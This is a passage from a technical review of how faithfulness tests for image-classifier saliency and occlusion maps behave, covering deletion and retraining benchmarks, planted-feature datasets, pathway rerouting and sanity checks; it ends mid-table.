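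Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found nearly this result with breast scans in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They trained a transformer to classify MRI scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", and graded seven attribution methods on 116 test scans. They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patches with a fixed intensity, and the fourth, attention masking, stopped the network from using them at all. The table gives some of the deletion scores, where lower is better.

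| Order of removal | Black | Minimum intensity of the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With a black fill, the best method beat a random order by less than 0.01, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176, and HiResCAM beat it by 0.095. Which of the two leading methods came first also depended on the fill.

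The black and white values lay outside the test scans' intensity range, which probably made them unusually disruptive. Replacing patches with the scan's minimum intensity separated the methods almost as well as attention masking did. A moderate fill may therefore be good enough for some purposes, but the study tested only one network on one dataset, and the network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

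Poolpol and colleagues also point out that one method can look better than another just because it has access to the class. Some methods explain the score for a particular class, while others show only where the network attends in general. When the researchers averaged the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes, Grad-CAM's deletion score under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475. They did not test occlusion maps.

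*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) tests a method closely related to occlusion maps on networks that label every pixel of a photograph. The method masks each cell of a grid and records the drop in the target object's score. It did best on deletion but was the least stable under small changes to the image, and a gradient method did best on insertion. The deletion result follows partly from the method's design, since the map and the test both measure the effect of covering part of the image.

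### Retraining on the covered images

If the problem is that the network has not seen altered images before, the direct solution is to train on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) does this with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The researchers compute a map for every training and test image, replace the pixels it ranks highest with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the maps found the informative pixels, the new network should be much less accurate.

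Removing pixels at random gives the clearest evidence that retraining matters. ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.68% on intact ImageNet photographs. When 90% of the pixels were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

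Hooker and colleagues found that three basic methods (gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) were no better than a random ranking. Two ways of combining many noisy copies of the maps from these methods did much better. The researchers did not test occlusion, so their results don't show how it would compare.

ROAR removes the effect of unfamiliar images by retraining, but it then measures the accuracy of a different network from the one that produced the map. This is a serious problem if a class has several views. In the informal example from the multi-view theory, a network that has learned only wheels recognises 90% of cars, and a correct map highlights the wheels. If ROAR removes the wheels from every image, the new network learns windows and also recognises 90% of cars. Accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR gives the correct map the worst possible grade.

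Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until all the redundant features are gone, and they recommend removing pixels in stages to find the point where it drops. That point shows when the data no longer contained evidence for the class, but not which evidence the original network used.

The ROAR paper's own check on artificial data has a similar difficulty. Each example has 16 inputs, of which only four contain information about the class, but random noise shared across the inputs affects all 16. When the 12 uninformative inputs are removed first, accuracy falls quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stays level until the informative inputs start to go. The paper counts this as a success for ROAR. But a linear model fitted to such data gives weight to the 12 inputs because they help it cancel the shared noise. They are suppressors, like the road in the earlier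 example of white and black cars. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the original model used these inputs, while ROAR correctly showed which inputs are informative.

Retraining also lets the network learn from the shape of the covered area. If a map always highlights a car's wheels, covering them leaves two round grey holes in each photograph, and a new network can learn that these holes mean "car". In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured how much class information the holes contain by training a network on the masks alone, without any pixels from the photographs. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one method, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

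They describe the problem with mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *C* is the class, *M* the mask and *x*′ the image with its holes filled, then

*I*(*C*; *x*′) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information the mask would add to the filled image. If the holes are easy to see, the third term is zero, and the information in the mask's shape counts in full.

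To make the holes hard to see, Rong and colleagues replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, using 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, and add a little noise. With this fill, called noisy linear imputation, the ranking of saliency methods depends much less on whether the most or the least important pixels are removed first. The rank correlation between the two orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with the correlation rising from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first. They therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time to grade one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds, and named the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias".

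ROAD tests the original network, which is a clear improvement. But agreement between tests doesn't prove that they are right, and the new fill probably favours compact maps. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so if a map marks isolated pixels, averaging their neighbours restores most of the content, whereas more is lost if the marked pixels are close together. Smoothness had already affected ROAR scores in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), where smoothing alone brought one method's maps level with those of the two best methods.

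### Reaching the same answer by another route

All of these tests measure the classifier's output. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) examine whether the classifier uses the same internal features to produce that output when part of the image is covered. They call it "pathway rerouting" when the features differ.

To see how far rerouting can go, they built EQO, an optimiser that directly targets a high insertion score. It searches for five nested masks that keep from 10% to 90% of the image. At each size, it adjusts the mask over 100 steps to raise the logit of the predicted class, with a penalty for keeping too much or too little. The map is the average of the five masks.

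These maps had by far the highest insertion scores, but they looked like scattered fragments. They also did badly on deletion, even though both scores came from the same ranking of pixels. That mismatch is a warning sign, because a ranking that put the decisive evidence first should do well on both tests.

For a more direct check, Zhang and McMillan looked at the channels in the last block of layers before the classification. For each photograph, they:

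1. Switched off the channel whose loss lowered the probability of the predicted class most.
2. Repeated this, adding one channel at a time, until the probability had fallen to half its original value or less.
3. Ran the insertion test again with all of these channels switched off.
4. Divided the new insertion score by the old one to get a ratio, ρ.

If ρ is 0.4, 40% of the insertion score remains without the channels that supported the original prediction. A value near 1 means that the classifier's scores on the partly covered images hardly depended on those channels. The table gives the results for 3,000 ImageNet photographs.

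| Method | Insertion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | ρ, VGG16 | ρ, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO without constraints | 0.729 | 0.849 | 0.793 | 0.822 |
| EQO with the strict filter | 0.512 | 0.590 | 0.360 | 0.422 |
| EQO with the looser filter | 0.566 | 0.626 | 0.423 | 0.458 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.563 | 0.388 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.480 | 0.357 | 0.382 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.473 | 0.516 | 0.368 | 0.408 |

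The unconstrained method's score fell to about 80% of its original value, compared with 36% to 46% for the other methods in the table. Switching off the same number of random channels on VGG16 left every method's score above 99% of its original value, so the choice of channels matters. The gap between the unconstrained method and the others also remained on VGG16 when Zhang and McMillan moved the test to two earlier layers and tried other stopping points.

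The black-image test gave the optimiser a completely black image and the task of making the network predict each of the 999 classes it had not already chosen. Without constraints, the optimiser succeeded for 93% to 100% of the classes on five convolutional networks and for 99.5% on a transformer. A black image contains no evidence for any of these classes, but the mask mixes the image with a fill that is not black, so the optimiser can draw a pattern that the network recognises. Fong and Vedaldi's masks had produced swirls on a cup in much the same way.

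Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, filters the optimiser's gradients. The strict version blocks any change that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original photograph. The looser version only stops units that were inactive on the original from becoming more active. Both reduced success on the black image to 0.4% or less in every network they were tried on. With VGG16 and ResNet50, both still had higher insertion scores than the existing methods on ImageNet. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, the looser version stayed ahead at 0.606, but the strict version scored 0.513, below Grad-CAM's 0.588 and RISE's 0.541. One check isn't enough, because another version of the filter had an ordinary ρ of 0.424 on VGG16 but still produced 95% of the requested classes from a black image.

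Zhang and McMillan discuss the ratio's limits. It can rank methods, but no particular value shows that a map is faithful. Setting channels to zero can also put the network in an unnatural state, much as covering part of an image with a black square gives it an unnatural input. On the transformer, where they masked patches instead of channels, the unconstrained method's ratio of 0.453 was slightly lower than those of two established methods.

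Zhang and McMillan did not test ordinary occlusion maps. The nearest methods they compared are RISE and Extremal Perturbation, which optimises a smooth mask of fixed size. Both had ratios at the low end of the range, so covering parts of an image doesn't by itself produce the extreme rerouting that EQO showed. A sliding square should be even less likely to cause it, because nobody adjusts the square's shape to raise the score.

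Rerouting could also cause an occlusion map to miss a feature that the network uses. Suppose a network recognises a car by its wheels, and its window detectors affect the output only when the wheels are missing. Covering the wheels then makes the network rely on the windows instead, so the score hardly changes and the map stays dark over the wheels, as it would over a region the network ignores. A researcher could distinguish the two cases by recording which channels support the prediction before and after covering the wheels, much as Zhang and McMillan did for their masks.

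### Better fills, masked training and agreement

One reply from defenders of masking methods is to fill the gap with realistic content. *GANMEX* (2020) uses a generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce realistic images, to create the baseline when explaining why a network chose one class over another. Occlusion with this baseline did best overall in a ROAR test, ahead of occlusion and other methods with simpler baselines. That is encouraging, but ROAR scores a map by what new networks can learn from the data, so the result doesn't establish that the maps were faithful to the original network.

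Realistic fills also change the meaning of the score. If a generator is given a car with a hole where the front wheel should be, the most realistic fill is a wheel. The classifier's output then hardly changes, however much it depends on wheels. To avoid this, the generator has to draw something specific in place of the wheel, such as the corresponding part of an object from another class, and the score then depends on that choice. Chanchal and colleagues add that a generator is another network whose behaviour nobody fully understands.

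Another reply is to train the classifier on covered images from the start. When Jain and colleagues did this with ResNet-50, its own LIME map became the best predictor of which patches would change its answers. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) train a classifier together with a second network that draws a mask for each image. They fill the masked areas with random noise that has the same average and spread as the image. The classifier learns from both the full and the masked image, and an extra term in the training objective keeps its internal representations of the two similar. On five tasks, its accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary classifier.

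Training with masks makes masked images familiar to the classifier, but it can't explain a classifier already trained without them. It may also bring back the problem that Rong and colleagues found, because the two networks learn together and the one that draws the mask could signal the class through the mask's shape. Formby and colleagues require masks to be smooth and to cover much of the image, which limits such signals without directly penalising them.

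Some ordinary classifiers, such as Allen-Zhu and Li's ResNets, were already trained with CutOut, which blanks out squares in the training images. The objection that the squares are unfamiliar is therefore weaker for those networks. But if Li and colleagues are right that such training teaches a network more views, it also changes the set of features that the maps are supposed to reveal.

The simplest response is to repeat the map with several fills and trust only the results they share. If covering the wheels lowers the car logit with a black fill and raises it with a grey one, at least one of those changes comes from the fill. Agreement between fills is less informative, because different fills can share a fault. In the experiments by Chanchal and colleagues, regions from four fills overlapped well with one another (average Dice scores of 0.56 to 0.78) but less with ConvAD's regions (at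 most 0.2 to 0.47), and all four fills missed the ibex.

A control can reveal some shared faults. Poolpol and colleagues and Hooker and colleagues both compared their maps with a random ranking, and researchers can make a similar comparison for an occlusion map. If a square over the wheels lowers the car logit by 3, and squares of the same size over the sky and road lower it by 2.5 on average, most of the drop may have nothing to do with the wheels.

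## Experiments in which the right answer is planted in advance

Tests that cover or remove pixels can't check the map against a known answer, because nobody knows beforehand what the network relies on. Several groups have therefore built images for which they know the answer. Suppose every training photograph of a car carries a small yellow sticker, no other photograph has one, and nothing else in the pictures helps to tell the classes apart. A network that classifies new photographs correctly must be using the sticker, and a faithful map should highlight it.

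Researchers plant a feature that predicts the class, confirm that the trained network relies on it, and then check whether the maps highlight it. They need to confirm this because a network may use only part of what they planted. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) planted informative objects both in the centre and at the edge of each image. Their network reached 100% accuracy on the training images but relied only on the objects at the edge. A map that marked the centre as unimportant would have been correct, but anyone who assumed that the network used every planted object would have judged it wrong.

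### A digit and a decoy

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image consists of two squares of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One square contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a decoy, a box with two diagonals, which looks the same in every image and gives no information about the class. The digit is on top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

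Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet18 and a simpler, fully connected network on images that each contained a digit and a decoy. Both networks classified 99.99% of new images correctly. When they set every pixel of the decoy to zero, almost no predictions changed. Both networks were therefore relying on the digit.

The gradient maps still highlighted the decoy as well as the digit. Shah and colleagues suspected this happened because the digit sometimes appears where the decoy is. They use the term feature leakage for cases where a map for one image also marks places that hold the signal in other images. To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always on top. The gradient maps for networks trained on this version highlighted only the digit. The results were similar with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

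Adversarial training also removed the leakage. This method alters each image slightly in the way that most increases the network's error, and trains the network to classify the altered image. Gradient maps for the adversarially trained networks highlighted the digit and left the decoy dark.

A bright decoy on the map is consistent with a correct calculation, because faint strokes of a digit drawn over the decoy could well change the output. The mistake is to read the map as showing what the network relied on in this image, which Shah and colleagues warn against.

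### Does occlusion leak too?

Shah and colleagues also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the problem. An image is a list of *d* blocks, and its label *y* is +1 or −1. One block, chosen at random from the first half of the list, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by *y*. Every block also contains a little noise, and the blocks in the second half contain only noise. The theorem applies to a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width that separates the two classes by the largest possible margin, which is the classifier that training produces if it converges. For this classifier, the gradient has the same nonzero size in every block of the first half and is zero in the second half. The map therefore excludes the blocks that never contain the pattern, but it doesn't show which block contains the pattern in a given image.

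The reason is easiest to see with ten blocks of one number each and no noise. An image with label +1 might be (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Let *s* be the sum of the first five numbers. Apart from a constant factor, the classifier in the proof computes

*f* = max(0, *s* + 1) − max(0, 1 − *s*).

Only the sum matters, so a small change to any of the first five numbers has the same effect on the output.

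Occlusion gives a different result for the same classifier. The output for this image is 2. Replacing the third number with 0 lowers the output to 0, so the third block scores 2. The other blocks already contain 0, so they score 0. Occlusion with a fill value of 0 therefore finds the signal exactly, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

A bad fill value brings the leakage back. If the fill is 0.5, covering the third block lowers the output from 2 to 1, for a score of 1. Covering any of the other four blocks where the signal could have been raises the output to 2.5, for a score of −0.5. The last five blocks still score 0. The fill resembles a weak signal, and the network responds to it in every block where it has learned to detect one.

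Occlusion did leak in practice. In an appendix, Shah and colleagues applied five other attribution methods to the BlockMNIST networks, including occlusion with patches of 5 and 10 pixels, and all of them highlighted the decoy as well as the digit. As with gradients, the occlusion maps highlighted only the digit when it was always on top or when the network was adversarially trained. They show these results as pictures, without a score, so it isn't clear whether occlusion leaked more or less than gradients.

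An occlusion map can be bright on the decoy even though blanking the whole decoy changed almost no predictions. A prediction can stay the same while the logit moves, and a map whose colours are scaled to its own largest value can show small movements brightly. Covering part of the decoy also differs from blanking all of it. A 5-pixel patch covers about 3% of the decoy's square and leaves a broken box, and some broken boxes may look more like a digit than the whole box did. Covering the entire decoy and recording the logit would show how much of the brightness comes from these fragments.

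Wheels appear in different places in different photographs of cars, which is the same kind of variation that caused the leakage. An occlusion map could therefore mark a patch of road partly because the network often detects a wheel at that position in other photographs.

### Keeping the best and worst pixels

Shah and colleagues also looked for the problem in ordinary image collections, where they had planted nothing. They ranked the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient. They then made one copy of the dataset that kept only the top *k*% of pixels and another that kept only the bottom *k*%, trained a new network on each copy, and calculated

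DiffROAR = accuracy with the top pixels − accuracy with the bottom pixels.

A positive value means that the highly ranked pixels contain more information about the class. A random ranking gives zero on average.

For ordinary networks, the value was positive at every *k* below 100% on photographs of house numbers. On pictures of clothing, it was mostly no better than for a random ranking. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative when *k* was below about 40%, which means that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest.

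Adversarially trained networks had clearly positive values on all four datasets. The same pattern appeared in three other network designs. With 20% of the pixels kept, ordinary training gave values of roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while adversarial training gave about 15.

Like ROAR, DiffROAR tests new networks instead of the original one. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume the new networks are similar to the original. They repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with random noise in place of zeros and got the same results, but noise doesn't hide the shape of the removed area, which can also reveal the class. The negative values are strong evidence that large gradients don't mark the most informative pixels, but weaker evidence about what the original networks relied on, which is why the BlockMNIST experiment is needed.

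Adversarial training produces a different network, usually with lower accuracy on unaltered images. The clearer map describes that new network, so adversarial training doesn't help someone explain a network they already have.

### Labels decided by a coin toss

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) planted features in photographs of birds rather than in artificial images like those in BlockMNIST. They collected 1,200 photographs of each species from Flickr and trained ResNet-34 networks to tell pairs of similar species apart, such as the common tern and Forster's tern.

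Zhou and colleagues also reassigned the labels, because a network could otherwise classify the photographs by the birds alone, without using the planted feature. Each photograph kept its label with probability *r* and otherwise got the other species' label. A network that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever is larger. With *r* = 0.5, the bird gives no information about the label.

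After reassigning the labels, they altered the photographs with the positive label in one of five ways:

- blurring the outer part of the photograph
- darkening the centre
- shifting the colours in a stripe
- adding random pixels to a stripe
- printing a watermark, "IMG" followed by four digits, at a random place within a fixed area

Any accuracy above 50% must then come from the alteration. Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 classified more than 95% of the test photographs correctly.

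A map's score was the sum of the absolute values inside the area where the alteration could appear, divided by the sum for the whole image. For these networks the score should be close to 100%. A random map would score the share of the image that the area covers.

None of the five methods came consistently close to 100%. The best, a gradient-based version of SHAP, put an average of 69% of its scores in areas that covered 40% of the image. Zhou and colleagues plot the results for the other four methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME) without giving averages. LIME is the only one of the five that masks parts of the image. How well a method did depended heavily on the type of alteration.

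The methods often detected the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence. When a network classifies a photograph as negative because it has no watermark, the correct area to highlight is where the watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues point out that LIME can hide a watermark but can't easily create one. Occlusion has the same limitation, because covering an area with a grey square doesn't add a watermark. The occlusion map would therefore probably stay dark there, even though the network was responding to that area.

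They also varied how visible the alterations were, for example by changing the watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP found larger watermarks better, but no other method showed a consistent trend. This isn't encouraging for anyone who wants to use maps to find hidden flaws in a dataset, since people can usually spot obvious flaws without help.

In another experiment, they raised *r*, the share of labels left unchanged, so that the original content regained some of its predictive value. For a perfect classifier, Shapley's rules give the altered area at least 1.5 − *r* of the credit, so if 80% of labels are unchanged, it should get at least 70%. SHAP's scores for the watermark fell as *r* rose, as they should, but many other scores were outside the permitted range. These included SHAP's scores for other alterations, although SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

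### Networks with known settings

Zhang, Li and colleagues set their network's weights by hand, which removed the remaining doubt about what it computes. Their main network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, and it identifies which of several colours covers the most pixels. For each colour, one unit outputs 1 only if a pixel's red, green and blue values all match. Later layers count these pixels, and the count is the logit for that colour. All pixels of these colours therefore matter equally.

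Occlusion should work perfectly here if the fill is the background colour, because covering 300 pixels of a colour then lowers its logit by exactly 300. But Zhang, Li and colleagues also added channels that respond to any colour outside the planned set and randomly disturb the counts, to imitate how a trained network responds to unfamiliar input. A grey square would activate these channels. They found that the usual tests of saliency maps, which alter pixels, were unreliable in this setting even though the network's workings were completely known.

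The networks in these experiments are used only to reject methods. A method that fails on one of them can't be faithful for all networks of that kind, but one that passes might still fail on a trained network.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, used a less demanding test called BAM. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the first network's accuracy to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, but didn't reduce the second's. The test requires knowing only that the object matters more to the first network, not exactly how much it matters to either. The object's area should therefore be brighter on the first network's map.

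Grad-CAM showed this contrast best among the saliency methods. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, showed the dog's outline for both networks. In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene barely changed any of the network's logits. In over 80% of the images, every method except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still gave the area much higher scores with the dog than without it.

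BAM didn't test any masking methods, but occlusion would pass the second test almost automatically if the patch covered the whole dog. The classifier's outputs are nearly equal with and without the dog, and covering that area makes the two images identical, so the two occlusion scores would also be nearly equal. Smaller patches wouldn't guarantee this, because they would leave parts of the dog visible.

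### Artificial birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, come closest to testing the kind of claim people make about cars. They used computer graphics to create 50 species of bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. They removed a part by rendering the scene again without it, instead of covering it with a grey square. They also removed random parts from half of the training images, so the networks were familiar with incomplete birds.

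The correctness score measures how closely the map's ranking of the parts matches their ranking by the drop in the logit when each is removed in turn. A score of 0.5 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The completeness score combines several checks, such as whether the highlighted parts are enough for the classifier to make the same prediction and whether the map leaves unimportant parts unhighlighted. The table gives some of the results.

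| Method | Type | Correctness: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Transformer | Completeness: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Masking | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| LIME | Masking | – | – | – | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times input | Gradient | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
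| Grad-CAM | Gradient | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

LIME has no correctness score because Hesse and colleagues used a version that marks each region only as important or not. RISE ranked the parts well on the transformer and on VGG16 but hardly better than chance on ResNet-50. Scores varied between training runs, in one case by 0.03 for correctness, so the differences on ResNet-50 mean little. RISE was weaker on completeness, and Hesse and colleagues suggest this is because its coarse maps locate small parts poorly.

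The bird experiment didn't include plain occlusion, and its correctness score would have favoured that method. If the patches had the shape of the bird's parts and were removed by rendering the scene again, the occlusion map would contain exactly the numbers that the test uses as the right answer, so its score would be perfect by definition. The test would also miss the importance of redundant parts, as occlusion does. If the network could recognise the bird from either the tail or the wings alone, both the map and the test's right answer would rate each of them as unimportant.

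Redundancy of this kind is likely in FunnyBirds. Its 9 tails, 6 wings and 4 beaks can be combined in 216 ways, and there are only 50 species. If the species are drawn at random, the tail, wings and beak together should identify about four in five of them without the eyes or feet. One of the completeness checks allows for alternative sufficient sets by comparing the highlighted parts with whichever set they match best. But a map can get a full score for highlighting one sufficient set when the network uses two, so even this check can't show whether a map highlights every set the network uses.

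### How masking methods compare with gradient methods

Two other studies compare methods on images without planted features. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) tested attribution methods on three collections of remote-sensing images. Occlusion had the highest average score (0.73) on one measure of faithfulness, but occlusion and LIME both did worse on a measure of how stable a map is when the image changes slightly. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) ranked 23 methods on ImageNet networks, using a deletion test designed to avoid unfamiliar inputs, and found that integrated gradients could beat masking methods.

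| Test | Masking method | Result compared with gradient methods |
|---|---|---|
| BlockMNIST | Occlusion | Leaked, as they did; no scores |
| Bird photographs with artefacts | LIME | Behind gradient-based SHAP |
| Objects pasted into scenes (BAM) | None | No comparison |
| FunnyBirds, correctness | RISE | First on the transformer, second on VGG16, about level on ResNet-50 |
| FunnyBirds, completeness | LIME | First or joint first on two networks, joint second on the other |
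| FunnyBirds, completeness | RISE | Fourth or fifth of the five methods in the table above |
| Remote-sensing images, nothing planted | Occlusion | First on one faithfulness score, weaker on stability |
| ImageNet, nothing planted | Several | Integrated gradients could beat them |

Neither family consistently performs better, and the ranking changes with the network and the measure. There is especially little evidence on plain occlusion. BlockMNIST is the only planted-feature experiment here that applied it to trained networks, and it produced pictures but no scores.

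Newer benchmarks use harder images. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Some of the shapes are very small, which makes them a difficult test for methods with coarse maps. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) describes two other benchmarks. XAI-TRIS has images of 8 by 8 pixels and four kinds of task, which depend on increasingly complicated combinations of pixels. CLEVR-XAI has realistic computer-generated scenes and marks the objects needed to answer each question. Researchers can check locations exactly in both, but a correct location doesn't show which property of the object the network used.

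### Networks that have learned nothing

The reverse experiment uses a network that has no learned features for a map to find. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map looks the same for a trained network and one with scrambled weights, it can't be showing what the network learned in training.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports two tests. The first replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the first layer, and compared the maps at every stage. The second shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

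Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were scrambled, so these methods passed. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from a combination of it with Grad-CAM, barely changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without a trained network. This fits with BAM, where guided backpropagation drew the dog's outline whether or not the network needed the dog.

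Whether integrated gradients passes depends on how one compares the maps. After several layers had been scrambled, the shape of a bird was still visible in the map. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they included the signs.

The test is also inconclusive for other reasons. When only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still respond to the bird, and their strong responses will often still affect the output. A faithful map of this partly randomized network could therefore show the bird. Images of handwritten digits have a background of zeros, so any method that multiplies by the pixel value gives the background a score of zero and produces a map that shows the digit, whatever the weights are. The maps from the trained and randomized networks then look similar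 partly because of the image.

Passing the test also doesn't show that a method highlights the right features. A map of random numbers would pass, because it changes completely every time. The plain gradient passes too, but it highlighted the decoy in BlockMNIST. The test can still expose a method whose maps depend little on the network, such as guided backpropagation.

Occlusion would probably pass a test that scrambles the network's weights, because its scores come entirely from the network's outputs, and scrambling changes those outputs. The maps from before and after scrambling might still look somewhat alike if the signs of the scores were ignored, because covering a bird changes the picture's contrast more than covering plain sky does, and even an untrained network may respond to that.

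### From planted features to natural photographs

Yang and Kim acknowledge that success on their images doesn't guarantee success on natural photographs, but argue that failure is more informative because a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one. This is a reasonable guide, but it doesn't always hold. In BlockMNIST, the same methods leaked when the digit moved and mostly stopped leaking when it didn't. A failure therefore carries over only to photographs that share the property that caused it. Many photographs do share the property in this case, because the position of objects varies between them.

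Planted features, such as artificial lesions added to medical images, also tend to be easy to see. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that this may make attribution methods look better than they are. A method that tends to highlight whatever stands out will mark the planted feature even if the classifier doesn't use it. The paper calls for benchmarks in which the informative feature blends into its surroundings. By that standard, the yellow sticker would be a poor choice, and even SHAP's 69% on the bird photographs could be somewhat inflated.

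Planted experiments differ from natural photographs most in redundancy. Zhou and colleagues had to randomise the labels because networks could otherwise use features other than the planted one to predict the class. They demonstrated this with an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which each animal always appeared on its own kind of background. The dataset's creators had assumed that a network trained on it relied on the background. Zhou and colleagues trained one and found that it was highly accurate with the animal alone, with the background alone, and with both. Natural photographs are probably more like this dataset than like photographs with randomised labels. The cleanest planted experiments therefore remove the redundancy that the multi-view theory is about.

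A more relevant test would plant two features that each predict the class perfectly, for example a small symbol on the left of the image and a different one on the right, with randomised labels so that nothing else in the image predicts the class. Researchers could train networks from many seeds and test each one with both symbols, either one and neither. The results would show whether the network had learned one symbol or both, and researchers could then check whether its occlusion map reflects the difference. As in the earlier car example, a probability map should look almost blank for networks that learned both symbols. The network that ignored the central objects in *AttributionLab* suggests that some networks would learn only one symbol, but a single network can't show whether the choice varies with the seed.

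Even this test would start from a list of two features, but someone studying a network trained on ordinary photographs has no such list. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* points out that outlining the bird in a photograph doesn't solve this problem, because the network may also use the background. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real network, researchers train another one that must use a known feature and check that the chosen method finds it. For cars, the known feature could be a faint mark on the wheels, about as noticeable as the details the real network might use. If the occlusion map misses this mark, dark wheels on the real network's map are not evidence that the network ignores wheels.

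## Comparing maps with features found by other means

Planting features in training images lets researchers check occlusion maps against a known answer, but only for networks trained on those altered images. For a network trained on ordinary photographs, researchers can look for features in other ways and check whether an occlusion map would have revealed them. Some candidate features are image properties, such as texture, that an occluding square can't remove without also removing other properties. Other candidates are units or directions inside the network.

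### Texture and shape

A network might recognise elephants by their wrinkled grey skin instead of their outline. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* using style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface texture of another. They made 1,280 images with conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat with elephant skin, from pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. ResNet-50 gave the cat with elephant skin a 63.9% probability of "Indian elephant", and no kind of cat was among its top three answers.

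When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16 and 42.9% for AlexNet, the most shape-oriented of the four networks. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. For a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures, 81% of such answers matched the shape. The bias toward texture therefore depends on the training data.

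Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the conflict images were unfair. The borrowed texture also included colour and pieces of outline, and it filled the background as well as the object, so the texture class took up more of the image. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

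Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, while a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up parts such as wheels. They smoothed away texture with a filter that keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

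| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
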